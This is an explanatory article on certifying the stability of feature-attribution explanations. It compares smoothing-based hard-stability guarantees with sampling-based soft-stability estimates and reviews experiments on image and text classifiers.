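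When the radius covers all the features outside S, hard stability is the same as sufficiency over inputs where each of those features takes only its real value or 0. If the model also gives S alone the same label as the full input, the stability rate at that radius is a precision. Its distribution is the one used in the official Anchors code for text, which hides each word outside the rule with probability 1/2.

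At smaller radii, the inputs with added features stay close to the masked input, which may be far from the full input. The set {5} alone scores −1 and gets label 0. Revealing any one other feature brings the score to at most 4, which is too low to change the label. {5} is therefore hard stable at radius 1, but for the wrong label. Xue and colleagues define a separate property, consistency, to address this. It requires S alone to get the same label as the full input and takes one query to check.

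### The earlier proof: average over random masks

Checking hard stability directly can take an enormous number of queries. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches, so an explanation containing 16 of them leaves 2⁴⁸ possible sets of patches to add. They changed the model so that no single feature could affect its output much, instead of checking every set.

Multiplicative smoothing runs the original model on many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the scores. Each copy keeps each feature with probability λ. Suppose we reveal d more features. The chance that a random mask leaves at least one of them visible is at most λd. If it leaves none visible, the original model receives the same input as before. Otherwise, its score for any label, which lies between 0 and 1, changes by at most 1. The averaged score therefore changes by at most λd.

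Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its rate of change Lipschitz. In the worst case, the leading label loses λd and the runner-up gains λd, so the label stays the same up to a radius of

r = (leading score − runner-up's score) / (2λ),

with both scores measured on the explanation alone. With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, r is 2.4, so the label survives any addition of two features.

The proof doesn't require the features to be masked independently, and Xue and colleagues use this to compute the average exactly. They place the features at fixed points around a circle with 64 positions and keep those inside an arc that covers a share λ of the circle. Rotating the arc through all 64 positions gives 64 masks, and each feature is visible in exactly a share λ of them. The guarantee therefore takes 64 queries and has no sampling error. An exact average over independent masks of n features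 would take 2ⁿ queries.

### Small radii and a less accurate model

The gap between two scores can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). To cover one extra feature, λ must be 1/2 or less, and to cover four, it must be 1/8 or less. The smoothing also removes features from the explanation itself. If 16 of 64 patches are visible and λ is 1/8, the original model receives only two patches on average, so it is rarely confident.

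DebugML, a blog where both teams summarise their work, reports results for a Vision Transformer image classifier, using the top 25% of SHAP's features as the explanation. At λ = 1/8, about 20% of 2,000 images had an explanation that was consistent and hard stable with a radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so this is about one extra patch at best.

The true radii may be much larger. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the label in 250 images, the explanations often remained stable at radii up to half the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no such addition exists, but the difference suggests that the formula greatly underestimates the radius. It relies on a limit that holds for every input and every mask, rather than one specific to the explanation being tested.

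The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, which is less accurate than the original. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives figures for the Vision Transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model that sorted tweets into four emotions:

| λ | Largest possible radius | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
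| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Xue and colleagues called the loss of accuracy small, although they found a pronounced drop for ResNet50, an older type of image network. The conclusions probably differ partly because Xue and colleagues first trained each model further on masked inputs, whereas the draft describes its classifiers as off the shelf.

### Sampling additions instead

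The Stability Certification Algorithm of Jin and colleagues leaves the model unchanged. It samples random additions to the explanation and counts how many keep the predicted label the same. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier and any attribution method.

Each addition of up to r features must be equally likely. Picking a size between 0 and r at random and then picking the features wouldn't achieve this, because there are many more large additions than small ones. With m hidden features, the algorithm instead picks size k with probability

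C(m, k) / [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, r)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. It then reveals k hidden features at random.

The estimated stability rate is the share of N such samples that get the same label as the explanation alone. Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about this estimate. The first again uses Hoeffding's bound, and shows that 738 samples are enough to estimate the stability rate to within 0.05 with a failure probability of at most 0.05.

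The second theorem covers the case where every sample keeps the label. As with a clean record in a dataset, this puts an upper limit on the share of failures. With confidence 1 − γ, at most a share ε of all additions change the label if

N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so 59 samples are enough.

Both numbers apply to one explanation and one radius chosen in advance. Someone who tests 20 radii and reports the largest one at which no sample failed has to divide γ by 20, which raises the number of samples needed per radius from 59 to 117.

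### A "hard" certificate that allows exceptions

The second theorem guarantees less than hard stability, which Jin and colleagues say it can certify. After 59 clean samples, one can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the additions keep the label, but hard stability requires all of them to.

In the experiments, an image has 196 patches, of which 49 form the explanation and 147 are hidden. At radius 10, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to add hidden patches to the explanation. Even if a certificate with ε = 0.05 is correct, about 5 × 10¹³ of these additions could still change the label.

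Small radii don't require sampling. At radius 1 there are 148 possible additions, counting the empty one. Checking them all takes fewer queries than the 738 needed for a soft estimate, and it determines with certainty whether the explanation is hard stable for the original model. Radius 2, the largest radius smoothing can certify at λ = 0.25, has 10,879 additions, which is still feasible for one image. Radius 3 has about 530,000 additions.

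Even a very good explanation will often fail to produce a clean run. If 99% of additions keep the label, there is only about a 55% chance that all 59 samples will keep it. The first theorem is more useful for such an explanation, because a few failures only lower the estimate. However, one flipped label is enough to disprove hard stability.

For this reason, a targeted search for a bad addition can be more informative than further random samples. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) studies a different kind of stability, whether attribution scores stay similar when the input changes. It adds an adversarial search to its random tests because no finite random sample can cover every direction in a high-dimensional space. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

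### Most samples are large additions

A stability rate "up to radius r" mostly measures the effect of adding close to r features, at least when r is small. With 147 hidden patches, 99% of the additions at radius 2 reveal exactly two patches, and about 93% of those at radius 10 reveal exactly ten. Even if revealing any one patch alone changed the label, the rate at radius 10 would not visibly change.

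At large radii, the opposite happens because most of the possible additions reveal close to half of the 147 patches, or about 74. At radius 100, about 95% of the samples reveal between 62 and 85 patches. Raising the radius from 90 to 147 hardly changes which additions the algorithm draws, so a certificate at radius 140 adds almost nothing to one at radius 90.

Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that would avoid this problem, which is to estimate a separate rate for each size and report the lowest. For {1} in the linear model, the rates for adding one, two, three and four features are 75%, 67%, 75% and 100%. The lowest is 67%, whereas the standard definition gives 75% at radius 4. Estimating each rate separately takes more queries. For ten sizes, with an error of 0.05 and a total failure probability of 0.05, each size needs 1,199 samples, or about 12,000 in total.

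### Experiments on images and tweets

Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks. They compared LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients and MFABA) and a random choice of features. Each explanation was the top 25% of the features, which were patches for images and tokens (words or parts of words) for text.

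The draft sets both the error and the failure probability to 0.1, which takes 150 samples. In one example, 145 of the 150 samples (96.7%) at radius 4 kept the label "cardoon", so the certificate supports a true rate of at least 86.7% with 90% confidence. The five flipped labels rule out hard stability. If all 150 samples had kept the label, they would have supported a rate of at least 98.5%.

Explanations that look alike can have very different stability rates. For one image, DebugML gives a rate of 0.37 at radius 2 for LIME's explanation and 0.76 for SHAP's, although the two overlap considerably. In another case, the model predicted "sea turtle" from LIME's patches alone, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

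On average, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates for the image models, and every method did better than random choice. The methods were harder to tell apart for RoBERTa. Nearly all the radii certified by smoothing were tiny, so those certificates barely distinguished the methods.

The draft reports that soft stability reached radii up to a hundred times as large as hard stability for the Vision Transformer. This comparison overstates the advantage because a smoothing certificate allows no exceptions. An explanation with a stability rate of 99% fails under hard stability but scores 0.99 under soft stability. The largest soft radii are also little more informative than moderate ones, for the reason given above. For RoBERTa, Jin and colleagues found smoothing competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 0.125, which makes the model much less accurate.

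### What mild smoothing changes

Sampling doesn't need a smoothed model, but smoothing can make explanations more stable. Jin and colleagues tried values of λ of 0.5 and above, which hide at most half the features on average. Stability rates generally rose, most clearly for the two ResNets, and more for RoBERTa than for the Vision Transformer. They note in the draft that more smoothing didn't always increase stability.

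These tests used 200 images and 200 tweets, with a random 25% of the features as the explanation. Because these explanations were random, the tests show that smoothing makes the model less sensitive to added features, but not how much it helps a LIME or SHAP explanation. Jin and colleagues also say that mild smoothing preserves accuracy. That seems generous at λ = 0.5, where the Vision Transformer's error rate rises from 10.7% to 19.1%.

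Their theory of why smoothing helps starts by splitting the model's score into contributions from sets of features. A set contributes only when all its features are visible. A random mask leaves all k features of a set visible with probability λᵏ, so smoothing multiplies the set's contribution by λᵏ and suppresses interactions among many features most. At λ = 0.8, single features keep 80% of their contribution, pairs keep 64% and sets of five keep 33%.

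Let g be how far the score can move before the label changes, and let Q be the total size of the contributions an addition brings in, averaged over additions. At most a fraction Q/g of additions can move the score by more than g, so the stability rate is at least 1 − Q/g. Smoothing raises this lower bound to 1 − λQ/g. For example, at λ = 0.8, a lower bound of 70% would become 76%.

The printed proof has a gap because it counts only interactions among the newly revealed features and omits those between a new feature and one already in the explanation. Suppose the score is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. If feature 1 is the explanation, revealing feature 2 changes the score by 1, but the formula in the proof gives 0. Including the missing interactions makes Q larger, but smoothing multiplies each of them by at most λ, so the improvement by a factor of λ still holds.

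The result has two other limits. A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a higher stability rate. The theorem uses the same g before and after smoothing, although smoothing can also bring the score closer to the decision boundary.

### Stable explanations can be long or irrelevant

Like sufficiency, stability can't justify the number of features in an explanation, because the full set always passes. In the experiments, explanations were fixed at 25% of the features, and the draft reports that larger selections tended to be more stable. The stability rates of two explanations are comparable only if the explanations are the same size.

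Xue and colleagues also tried choosing the explanation's size by adding features in the order a method ranked them until the explanation was consistent and met two stability conditions. The label had to stay the same after revealing any one additional feature, and after hiding any one feature outside the explanation from the full input. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and simple gradients the most, but the differences were often small. This heuristic doesn't guarantee a smallest set.

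Stability also doesn't show that the model relies on the chosen features. In the linear model, the input (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) scores 1 and gets label 0. Its score never exceeds 2, whichever features are visible, so every set of features, including the empty one, is consistent and hard stable at every radius. But over all binary inputs, the smallest sufficient explanation is {1}, because the score can't reach 5 unless feature 1 changes. The stability test can't detect this because it hides a feature by setting it to 0, which is already feature 1's value in this input. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how features are hidden.

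Other measures of stability have the same weakness. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how clearly repeated runs separate the features' scores, and notes that this measure can reach its maximum even when the scores are completely unfaithful. For example, a method that always returned the same arbitrary ranking would reach the maximum.

The certificate covers one fixed set of features and one input. It doesn't guarantee that LIME or SHAP would choose similar features for a slightly different input or a retrained model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives theoretical guarantees for both kinds of change. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that certification of explanations "barely exists" compared with certification of predictions.

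*Certified Circuits* (2026) also applies random deletion to another kind of explanation: circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It randomly deletes examples from the dataset used to find the circuit, and leaves out components on which it can't reach a reliable decision. It then certifies that the circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to that dataset.
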